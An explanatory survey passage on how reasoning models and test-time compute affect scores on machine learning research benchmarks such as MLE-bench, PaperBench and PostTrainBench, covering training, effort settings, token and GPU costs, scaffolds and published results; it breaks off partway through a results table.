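# Reasoning models and test-time compute on machine learning research benchmarks

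## Reasoning models, ways of spending compute, and the benchmarks

A reasoning model is a large language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. A conventional model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, lacks that training and answers more or less immediately. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024, and the other large developers have since released their own.

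Some benchmarks test these models on machine learning research. The model gets a task, a computer and a time limit. It writes code, trains other models and submits a result for scoring. A program called the scaffold gives the model prompts and tools, runs its code and controls when the model may stop. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and one complete attempt at a task is called a run.

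People watch these scores because an agent that can do machine learning research could speed up the development of its own successors. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) write in *MLE-bench* that their benchmark could serve as a measure in three company safety policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Test-time compute is all the computation a model uses on a task after training. On these benchmarks, an evaluator can increase it by switching to a reasoning model, raising the model's effort setting, extending the run, or allowing more attempts. Writers often use one name for all four, which makes it hard to tell what produced a higher score.

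### How training produces a reasoning model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. A model that must answer a hard question at once can therefore do little computation first. A chain of thought allows more, because the model can write down a partial result, read it back and build on it. Users could already get some of this benefit from conventional models by asking them to think step by step. o1 added training aimed at the chain of thought itself.

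To train a reasoning model, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to compare attempts, which is to subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's own. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training at this stage reinforces whatever habits of thinking lead to right answers, without anyone writing example chains of thought for the model to copy.

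OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, lists some of those habits. The model learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI also reported that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more thinking at test time.

Developers now train this way on long tasks with tools as well as on single questions. DeepSeek builds each training task from a problem, an environment and a system that verifies the outcome. Some of its coding tasks start from public GitHub repositories and include failing tests that a correct change must make pass. If the agent crashes its own environment, the trainers count the attempt as a failure. A recent reasoning model has therefore repeatedly practised writing code, running it and reading the error messages. This practice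 may matter as much as the extra tokens when the model beats a conventional one on a research benchmark.

### What an effort setting changes

Long chains of thought take time and cost money, so developers let users choose how much a model thinks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design for language models, surveys the available settings. OpenAI's settings range from none to max, and those for Anthropic's Claude range from low to max. Google's Gemini has a "thinking level" setting, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 offer low, high and max.

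DeepSeek's report shows how a developer can build such a dial. During reinforcement learning the system prompt contains an effort number *b* between 1 and 100, and the trainers charge the model for each thinking token at a price that depends on *b*. An attempt with ℓ thinking tokens loses

penalty = min( C, k(b) × ℓ / L ), where k(b) = k₀ × exp( −(b − b_min) / τ ).

Here *L* is a reference length, *C* caps the length penalty, *k₀* is the penalty rate at the lowest effort *b_min*, and *τ* controls how fast that rate falls as the requested effort rises. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same *b*, so a short correct answer scores much higher than a long correct one at low effort but only slightly higher at high effort. DeepSeek's public service maps low, high and max to *b* values of 50, 75 and 100. With an illustrative *τ* of 25, the penalty per thinking token would be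 37% of its low-effort value at high and 14% at max.

Changing the effort setting changes one line of the prompt, which the model has learned to respond to, and leaves the weights the same. The setting is not a budget, because the model does not stop at a fixed length. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared settings on eight models and concluded that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a ceiling that adjusts to the difficulty of the task. Setting names are not comparable between companies. DeepSeek's "low" is in the middle of DeepSeek's own scale, and other developers may train their settings differently.

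### Counting tokens

A rough formula covers most of what follows:

total tokens ≈ attempts × model calls per attempt × tokens per call.

In a model call, the scaffold sends text to the model and the model returns text. The tokens in a call are input (the instructions, the history so far and the output of the last program), thinking, and visible output such as code. For example, a run of 60 calls with 10,000 tokens each uses 600,000 tokens. An evaluator with ten times the budget can multiply the number of runs, the calls per run or the tokens per call by ten. The figures in the table are invented.

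| Way of spending | Attempts | Calls per attempt | Input + thinking + output per call | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 60 | 8,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.6 million |
| Deep thought | 1 | 60 | 8,000 + 91,000 + 1,000 | 6 million |
| Long run | 1 | 600 | 8,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 | 6 million |
| Many runs | 10 | 60 | 8,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 | 6 million |

Longer reasoning and longer runs use compute serially, so each step can build on earlier ones. Multiple separate runs use compute in parallel and can't use one another's results. An evaluator can either report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or submit the attempt that scores highest on some measure (best-of-k).

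Runs with the same total number of tokens can differ in cost because providers usually charge several times as much for output as for input. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI bills thinking tokens as output. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the deep-thought row costs about $28 and the other two large rows about $11 each.

The table also understates how much input the long run can use, because it assumes a constant 8,000 input tokens per call. Many scaffolds append every result to the history and resend the whole history with each call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, 60 calls send about 1.8 million input tokens, while 600 calls send about 180 million, a hundred times as many. The history may outgrow the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, before the 600th call. The scaffold then has to replace the older parts with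 a summary. This is called context compaction, and it can lose information that the agent still needs.

Input tokens also outnumber output tokens in practice. Chan and colleagues counted 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens for one pass of o1-preview through the 75 tasks of MLE-bench, or about 1.7 million input and 200,000 output tokens per task.

The factors also change together, which makes it hard to isolate any one of them. On software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that raising effort from low to xhigh increased the average run from 14.7 calls to 28.4 and the input charge from $0.17 to $0.60. Switching thinking off can also lengthen a run. A smaller model, GPT-5.6-luna, averaged 21.5 calls with no thinking and 5.4 at low effort. So unless the number of calls is fixed, comparing effort levels measures the overall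 effect of the setting, not just the effect of extra thinking. Comparing a reasoning model with a conventional one is even harder to interpret because the weights differ too.

### GPU time and the clock

Tokens measure the work of the model that does the research, which usually runs on its developer's servers. The models it trains run on a separate machine that the benchmark provides, and they use GPU time there. A two-hour training job on one GPU uses two GPU-hours but no tokens while it runs, whereas an hour of thinking uses many tokens and leaves the benchmark's GPU idle.

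Whether tokens or GPU time costs more depends on the task. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, print the log of a run that took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. The tokens cost $4.62, and the GPU cost about $23 to $28 at the paper's rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour. By contrast, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on a single paper costs $400 in model charges, far more than renting the machine's one modest GPU.

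Nearly all these benchmarks set their limit in hours of wall-clock time, so thinking, waiting for a training job and repairing a crash all use up the same hours. More thought per call can therefore leave less time for experiments, though an agent that thinks little may still run out of time if it starts a job that is too large. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out a further difference from mathematics, where another attempt uses only tokens. In machine learning engineering, more attempts and more steps within an attempt both require more training runs.

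### Four benchmarks

**MLE-bench** consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI chose them by hand from 586 candidates. They rated 22 as low in complexity (an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time), 38 as medium and 15 as high. The 22 low-complexity competitions also form a smaller benchmark, MLE-bench Lite. In the standard setup, the agent has 24 hours per competition and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory, so one pass through the benchmark takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. The agent must train a model and submit a file of predictions for a test set whose answers it never sees. A tool checks whether the file is correctly formatted but gives no score, so the agent has to hold back some of the training data to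 measure how good its model is. The grader then places the result on the competition's original leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% in larger ones. The main metric, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that earn any medal. The comparison with the human leaderboard is approximate because the human competitors often had weeks or months but worked with older tools, and many of the test sets are new splits of the original data.

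**PaperBench** tests whether an agent can replicate a research paper from scratch. Starace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected as spotlights or talks. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, and may browse the web but not use the paper's original code. In the original experiments it had one A10 GPU and up to 12 hours. It submits a code repository with a script that should reproduce the results, and the graders run that script on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code generates from numbers the agent typed in. A rubric, written with one of each paper's authors and hidden from the agent, breaks the paper down into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 pass-or-fail items across the 20 papers. Some items concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match. Each parent in the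 tree scores the weighted average of its children, and the score at the root is the replication score. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, does the grading. On papers that people had also graded, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed passes and false passes) of 0.83, which is good enough for averages, though grades on single items will often be wrong. A lighter variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code and never runs it.

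**PostTrainBench** covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues pair four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven target benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice, which makes 28 tasks. For each task the agent has 10 hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. During the run it can call an evaluation script to measure its model on the target, so, unlike on MLE-bench, it sees a score very close to its final one. It may not train on test questions or substitute another model for the one supplied. A language model checks the code for both violations, and a flagged run receives the base model's score. The overall score weights each target by 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is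 that of the developer's own post-trained version of the model. Targets on which professional post-training gains little therefore count for more. AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, carries 23% of the weight, and the function-calling test carries 7%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, released **RE-Bench** in November 2024. It has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, which human experts also worked on for comparison. The tasks range from speeding up a kernel (a low-level GPU program) to fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *AIDE*). Starace and colleagues note that on most tasks the agent can call a scoring function that measures its current solution perfectly. The scoring function suits an agent that tries many things and keeps what works, but it also removes part of a researcher's job, which is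 to find out whether an idea has worked.

### The AIDE loop

Many results on MLE-bench come from agents that use AIDE, a scaffold from Weco AI, or one of AIDE's descendants. In AIDE, Jiang and colleagues treat machine learning engineering as a search through programs. Each candidate solution is a complete Python script that computes its own validation score on data held back from training. AIDE stores the scripts in a tree, where each branch leads from a script to a revised version.

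1. **Draft.** While the tree has fewer first attempts than a preset number, AIDE asks the model for a new solution from scratch: a short plan, then a script.
2. **Run and record.** AIDE executes the script, and a language model reads the output, notes whether the script failed and extracts the validation score. Script and score become a node in the tree.
3. **Debug.** If the tree contains a broken script that has not used up its allowance of repairs, AIDE sends the model the script and its error log and asks for a fix that keeps the approach.
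4. **Improve.** Otherwise AIDE picks the working script with the best validation score and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that the next score shows what the change did.
5. **Submit.** When time or the allowance of nodes runs out, AIDE submits the output of the node with the best validation score.

Suppose AIDE's first draft scores 0.80 and its second crashes because a library is missing. AIDE has the second draft repaired, and it scores 0.83. A change to that script scores only 0.82, so AIDE goes back to the 0.83 version and tries another change, which scores 0.85. If time runs out at this point, the 0.85 script's predictions become the submission.

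Each prompt contains a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which keeps the input short however long the run lasts. Running the scripts is more demanding, because every node requires one execution, as Ko and colleagues observe. In the MLE-bench version, a single script may run for up to nine hours, and a chain of repairs may be 20 steps deep. Chan and colleagues also changed AIDE to treat a script as broken if the script writes no submission file. They give the limit on nodes as 500 in their text but as 2,000 steps in their table of settings.

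In AIDE, a fixed rule rather than the model chooses between drafting, debugging and improving. A better model can write better scripts and repairs, but it cannot decide to drop a promising branch or save the last six hours for one large training job. AIDE runs can therefore show a lot about how well a model debugs but little about how well it plans across a whole run. The command-line scaffolds on PostTrainBench leave these planning choices to the model.

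### Planning, debugging and exploration in a run log

Explanations of why more compute helps tend to appeal to better planning, better debugging or wider exploration. Testing them requires identifying each of these behaviours in an agent's log. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point, a scheme for labelling log passages with 10 actions and finer categories below them. The planning label covers deciding what to do next, including splitting a task into subgoals, choosing a strategy and changing a plan. The scheme has separate labels for executing (carrying something out), evaluating (judging quality or correctness) and reflecting (the agent examining its own past process).

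*Planning* is a passage in which the agent sets out or revises a course of action beyond its next step, such as a task list or a division of the remaining hours between experiments. The passage still counts as planning if later entries in the log show that the agent didn't follow the plan.

*Debugging* starts with a sign of failure, such as an error message, a killed process or an invalid submission. The agent then makes changes to remove it while keeping the same approach, until the code works or the agent gives up on it. One can count how many failures the agent repairs and how many steps each repair takes.

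*Exploration* means trying a substantially different approach, such as another type of model, source of data or training method. An approach counts as explored once it has run and received a score. Trying a new learning rate for the same model is refinement. The line between exploration and refinement is a matter of judgement, so counts of "distinct approaches" depend on where a researcher draws it.

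The PostTrainBench log with the $4.62 bill shows how the labels apply. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for a coding test, and it began by listing seven tasks, which is planning. Its first training job, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after more than five and a half hours. The agent checked the clock, cut the data to 20,000 examples and raised the batch size. This counts as both debugging and planning, because the agent responded to a failure and revised its plan to fit the time left. Later the evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing, and the agent downloaded the file, which is only debugging. It then trained again on 30,000 examples. The condensed log shows the same basic training method throughout, so by the definition above the run contains refinement and almost no exploration.

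Counting the plans visible in an agent's log can understate how much a reasoning model plans, because some of its thinking may be hidden. With o1, OpenAI chose to show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. If an agent weighs five approaches in hidden thinking and writes code for one, its log will look like that of an agent that considered only one. Repairs and scored experiments leave traces in the code whatever the model thought beforehand, but planning may not.

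## Scores when a reasoning model replaces a conventional one

### MLE-bench in October 2024

The simplest test of a reasoning model is to change the model and keep the scaffold, machine and time limit fixed. In October 2024, a month after o1-preview came out, Chan and colleagues did this with four models, running them inside AIDE on all 75 MLE-bench competitions. They found that o1-preview won medals about twice as often as the best conventional model.

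| Model in AIDE | Type | Passes | Beat the median human team | Gold medal | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 16 | 29.4 ± 1.3% | 9.4 ± 0.8% | 16.9 ± 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 36 | 14.4 ± 0.7% | 5.0 ± 0.4% | 8.7 ± 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Conventional | 3 | 12.9 ± 2.2% | 4.4 ± 1.4% | 7.6 ± 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Conventional | 3 | 6.7 ± 1.4% | 1.7 ± 0.7% | 3.0 ± 1.0% |

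Each pass, or "seed" in the paper, is one attempt at every competition. The number after ± is one standard error, an estimate of how far the average is likely to be off by chance.

The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is 8.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so lucky runs cannot explain it. o1-preview also won gold medals and beat the median team roughly twice as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. These standard errors come from repeated runs on the same 75 competitions, so they don't measure how much the gaps would change on a different set.

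o1-preview won medals in 12 or 13 of the 75 competitions per pass, and about seven of those medals were gold. Kaggle requires five gold medals for the title of Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues mention this but warn against taking the comparison at face value, partly because some of the competitions never awarded medals.

The choice of scaffold affected scores more than the choice of model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4 ± 1.4% with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and 0.8 ± 0.5% with MLAB, another general-purpose scaffold. Its medal rate varied tenfold across scaffolds, while replacing it with o1-preview produced a twofold gain. Little can therefore be learned about models from a comparison in which each uses a different scaffold.

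The setup held the prompts, the GPU and the 24 hours constant but not the number of tokens, so the 8.2-point gain reflects both a differently trained model and more computation per call. Some of the gain also came from o1-preview making valid submissions more often, in 82.8% of attempts compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o.

### Could the models have memorised the solutions?

Kaggle competitions are public, and winners often explain their methods on the site's forums. A model trained on those posts could score well by recalling them. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce rows from the dataset of Kaggle's Titanic competition when given the first few.

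In one of two tests, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o did better on competitions whose text it may have seen in training. Models tend to give higher probability to text they saw in training, so the researchers measured GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition as the average probability its base model assigned to each token of the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better on competitions it was more familiar with.

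The researchers then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, keeping the information an agent needs but removing the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle. Over ten passes, GPT-4o won medals in 8.4 ± 1.0% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5 ± 0.6% with the originals.

A plagiarism detector compared the code of each medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks for the same competition and found no copying.

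This is decent evidence that GPT-4o was not simply reciting answers, but weaker evidence against subtler help from its training data. The difference between the two medal rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the result is compatible with a real drop of two points, almost a quarter of GPT-4o's score. A model might also recognise a competition from the competition's data even when the description is disguised. Neither the familiarity test nor the rewriting test used o1-preview. Longer thinking could plausibly make a model better at retrieving and adapting a half-remembered winning strategy, in which case some of o1-preview's lead would be recall. Chan and colleagues say that their tests offer no guarantee for later models, which have had more time to be trained on the same forum posts.

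### A conventional model wins on PaperBench

Six months later, PaperBench produced much less clear-cut results. Starace and colleagues gave six models the same basic scaffold, a loop in which the model calls tools (a command line, Python, a web browser and a file reader) until it ends the run or 12 hours pass. Each model attempted each of the 20 papers three times.

| Model in the basic scaffold | Type | Replication score |
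|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Conventional | 21.0 ± 0.8% |
| o1, high effort | Reasoning | 13.2 ± 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 6.0 ± 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 4.1 ± 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Conventional | 3.2 ± 0.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 2.6 ± 0.2% |

Reasoning models did not consistently outscore conventional ones here. A conventional model came first by almost eight points, and a reasoning model came last, behind GPT-4o. o1 scored three times as high as GPT-4o, a larger gain than on MLE-bench, but comparing only those two models would overstate the benefit of reasoning.

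Early stopping and trouble with tools seem to explain these scores. In the logs, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped well before the time limit, saying either that the replication was complete or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. o3-mini also often had trouble using the tools. Models therefore did better on the basic scaffold if they kept working and called tools correctly, and reasoning training had not yet given OpenAI's models an advantage in either. When Starace and colleagues used a second scaffold that prevented models from stopping early, o1 scored higher than Claude.

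MLE-bench and PaperBench tested different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The June 2024 version scored below o1-preview on MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions, while the upgraded version, which Anthropic released in October 2024, scored above o1 on PaperBench's replication tasks.

Starace and colleagues also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's rate limits prevented them from finishing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so it could have provided a comparison of the two modes in a single model, which none of the six models in the table does.

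### o1 scores below o1-preview

The full o1 did not beat o1-preview in its first published results on MLE-bench, which suggests that reasoning training is not the main factor in these scores. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), a document on safety testing released with the model in December, reports that o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when given ten attempts at each. o1 did so in about 24%, and a research version of o1 without the final safety training scored 10 points below o1-preview. With fewer attempts, o1 and o1-preview performed about equally, and both beat GPT-4o by at least 6 points.

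An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon offered an explanation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Roon said that OpenAI had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

The system card gives this some support. It calls the tested model "near-final" and reports that o1 did worse than o1-preview in a set of hacking contests, solving 13% of the university-level ones against o1-preview's 25%. It attributes this largely to o1-preview following instructions better. But Roon offered no new MLE-bench scores, and another user in the same exchange complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim. thezvi asked OpenAI which results described the released model and had no substantive answer two days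 later. The blogger's main objection was that a test of whether a model is dangerous should use the model that people will get.

If Roon was right, two versions of one reasoning model, or close relatives, can differ by 10 points or more on MLE-bench because of how well they follow instructions. That is larger than the 8.2-point gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o with a single attempt. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the numbers of attempts differ, but there is still reason to be cautious about crediting all of o1-preview's gain to reasoning.

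### OpenAI's system cards from o3-mini to GPT-6

OpenAI kept using both benchmarks in its system cards but changed them several times, so the scores from o1-preview through the models of 2026 cannot all be compared directly.

| System card | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 75 competitions, ten attempts: o1-preview 37%, o1 about 24% | Not yet released |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 75 competitions, ten attempts: o1-preview 37%, o3-mini below 27% | Not yet released |
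| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Dropped | No browsing: o4-mini 24%, o1 23%, o3 18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 30 competitions: ChatGPT agent highest, at 9% | 10 papers, no browsing: gpt-5-thinking highest |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex (late 2025) | 30 competitions | 10 papers |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | MLE-Bench Revised: 72 problems, new metric | Dropped |

The o3-mini card repeated o1-preview's 37% score and put o3-mini more than 10 points behind it. OpenAI also tested o3-mini on reproducing code changes made by OpenAI engineers, and the model scored 0%. It kept trying to call a nonexistent command-line tool instead of the Python tool it had, despite several examples in the prompt and system messages telling it that the format was wrong. The long, unsuccessful conversations that followed probably hurt its performance further. By contrast, o3-mini got 92% of self-contained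 coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews right on the first attempt.

OpenAI replaced MLE-bench with PaperBench in the card for o3 and o4-mini. It ran the benchmark at high effort and disabled web browsing because the original papers are online. Newer reasoning models again did not always score higher. The smaller model, o4-mini, scored one point more than o1, while o3 scored five points less than o1.

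o1's 23% on this card is also far above the 13.2% it had scored in the basic scaffold of the original PaperBench experiments. Taking away the browser is unlikely to have helped it. Some other part of the setup must have changed, most likely the scaffold, and so these scores cannot extend the original table.

The GPT-5 system card uses subsets of both benchmarks. OpenAI chose 30 MLE-bench competitions that it considered interesting and diverse, all with less than 50 GB of data and a running time under 10 hours, and 10 PaperBench papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system built to carry out tasks on a computer, had the best MLE-bench score, at only 9%.

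The 9% score is lower than o1-preview's 16.9% from the previous autumn, but the two scores are not comparable enough to establish a decline. The competitions are different, and OpenAI does not say that it used the AIDE scaffold for the 9% result. Changing the scaffold alone had once moved GPT-4o's score between 0.8% and 8.7%. With 30 competitions, one extra medal in a single pass also adds 3.3 points.

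OpenAI listed the same two subsets, as MLE-bench-30 and PaperBench-10, in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and again for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, so there was a stable series for a few months.

In 2026, OpenAI introduced a new set of research tests with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, and used the set again for GPT-6 Astra in September. The new set does not include PaperBench. OpenAI says it changed the tests because newer models can attempt realistic tasks from start to finish, and because some of its older measures had become too easy or contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. It concluded that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

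MLE-Bench Revised shares little with the 2024 version of MLE-bench except its name and some of its tasks. It has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the original competitions that best distinguished between models and replaced the others with machine learning problems from 2025 and 2026, which should reduce the risk of memorised solutions. The agent may now submit up to three times to a leaderboard and see its score on the test set, whereas the original gave it no score.

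The metric has also changed. OpenAI first uses a program with extra test-time compute to produce a range of strong solutions to each problem, then reports where an ordinary solution ranks among them. A percentile of 60 would mean that the agent beat 60% of these solutions, but would not show whether it would have won a medal against people. The standard of comparison therefore depends on how much test-time compute OpenAI used to produce it. OpenAI considers the revised benchmark more informative than the original but also closer to saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test stops distinguishing them.

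The new set includes a "Lite" version of PostTrainBench too, with 12 of the original 28 tasks and a limit of five hours instead of ten. The scoring is simpler. An agent earns 0 if its model is no better than the base model, 1 if it matches or beats the developer's own post-trained version, and a proportional score in between. Lite results are therefore not comparable with results on the full benchmark either.

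The most concrete recent figure on research work comes from a private debugging test, for which OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI describes as a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its indicative threshold for High capability. Astra also beat Sol on another test in the set, which asks the agent to make a small language model train faster on one GPU.

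These are large advances on a model that could not call the right tool in January 2025. But Sol and Astra are both reasoning models, so the results don't directly show how reasoning models compare with conventional ones. The later cards don't repeat the clean comparison from 2024, which tested both kinds of model in the same scaffold.

### What else changes with the model

Even in the 2024 comparison, reasoning training was only one of the differences between o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI describes o1's training data in general terms, as a mix of public data, data from partnerships and in-house datasets. That mix may have included more machine learning code than GPT-4o's training data, and the models may also differ in size.

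Comparing conventional models gives a rough idea of how much data, size and tuning affect scores, because these models differ in those respects but not in reasoning training. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals almost three times as often as Llama 3.1 405B. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored more than six times as high as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both ratios are larger than the twofold gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Reasoning training may have contributed to that gain, but other differences between models can produce gains well above that size.

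Training in the use of tools looks especially important. On OpenAI's test of its engineers' code changes, o3-mini scored 0% and o4-mini scored 39%, although both are small models that had learned to reason at length and they were released less than three months apart. OpenAI had corrected some grading errors in this test, but the correction covered both models, so it does not explain the gap. OpenAI attributes o3-mini's failure to poor instruction following and confusion over tool formats, and says that o4-mini improved on both.

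METR had the same problem when it tested o1 on autonomous tasks. According to thezvi, METR judged that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. METR also said it did not know which tool format OpenAI had used in training. A score obtained under those conditions partly measures how well the scaffold suits the model.

Differences in scaffolding may also help explain why early reasoning models looked so much better on MLE-bench than on PaperBench. On MLE-bench, AIDE prompts the model for a plan and a complete script, then runs the script itself, so a model that writes good programs but uses tools poorly is not held back. PaperBench's basic scaffold requires a long series of correct tool calls, and the model must decide when the work is done. No one has tested this explanation directly by running the same models on the same tasks in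 both kinds of scaffold.

Safety training can also shift scores. The two versions of o1 in the December 2024 card differed in their training after the reasoning stage, and the one without the additional safety training scored 3 points higher on MLE-bench.

A fair test of reasoning training would compare two models that have the same base, data and tool-use training and differ only in whether they learned to produce long chains of thought. Only a developer could build such a pair. Switching off thinking in a finished reasoning model is easier, but it measures only the effect of thinking at inference time, because the weights still reflect the reasoning training.

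### Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure the benefit of reasoning training without such a pair. Because models trained with more computation tend to score higher, the benefit can be expressed as how much more pre-training compute a conventional model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) This measure is called the compute-equivalent gain.

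The calculation starts with one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Epoch AI plots each model's benchmark score against its pre-training compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Call this curve *f*. If a reasoning model scores *S*, the curve gives the amount of compute *C\** at which a conventional model should reach the same score. Dividing by the compute *C* that went into the actual conventional model gives the result:

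compute-equivalent gain = C\* / C, where f(C\*) = S.

Suppose a conventional model scores 50%, and the curve for its family reaches 70% at ten times its compute. If the reasoning version scores 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at two effort settings, and o3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across all pairs and benchmarks, the central estimate was around 10, with individual values between 1 and 100. Epoch AI believes the reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so a gain of 10 would far outweigh the added compute. It suggests that this may be a bigger advance than the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, at least on these benchmarks.

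It also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Under that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off measures the effect of training, and the further gain from switching it on measures the effect of thinking. The two contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of roughly 3.2 from each.

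Epoch AI acknowledges that these assumptions are shaky. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, so it may include other improvements. The step from 3.5 to 3.7 is supposed to reflect only training, but it also adds computation at test time, because 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20. It is also uncertain which conventional model o3 was built on. The curves are based on few data points, some of which may be contaminated. Because a sigmoid is nearly flat at the top, a difference of a point or two can change the implied compute enormously for a model close to a perfect score.

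The estimate is based on a mock AIME mathematics exam, GPQA Diamond, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. All three consist of self-contained questions with short answers that are easy to check. Developers use similar questions for reasoning training, and Epoch AI expects the benefit to be largest on such questions. When it looked at a wider range of benchmarks, it found that reasoning models improved scores by more than 5 points on most of them, but brought no improvement on about 10%. Scores rose little on tasks such as writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

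Machine learning research could fall anywhere in that range. A Kaggle score is easy to check, but getting one takes hours of running code and dealing with problems, so we can't infer the gain on this kind of work from a tenfold gain on exam questions. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain for MLE-bench would require scores from several conventional models in one family, all with known training compute and the same scaffold. The 2024 experiments include only one conventional model from OpenAI, which is not enough to fit a curve.

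## Scores at different reasoning-effort settings

Comparing effort settings on a single model isolates the effect of extra thinking better than comparing different models, although the number of calls may also change. On machine learning research tasks, scores averaged over several models mostly rise with effort. Scores for individual models rise with effort for some and fall for others, and they usually come from very few runs.

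### Three runs per setting on PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues varied reasoning effort for two OpenAI coding models in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium, its default setting, while GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high than at medium.

| Model | Effort | Score | Tokens per run | Time used, of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 15.5 ± 0.4 | 1.05 million | 3 h 45 min |
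| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 19.7 ± 2.5 (or 8.3) | 0.96 million | 4 h 3 min |
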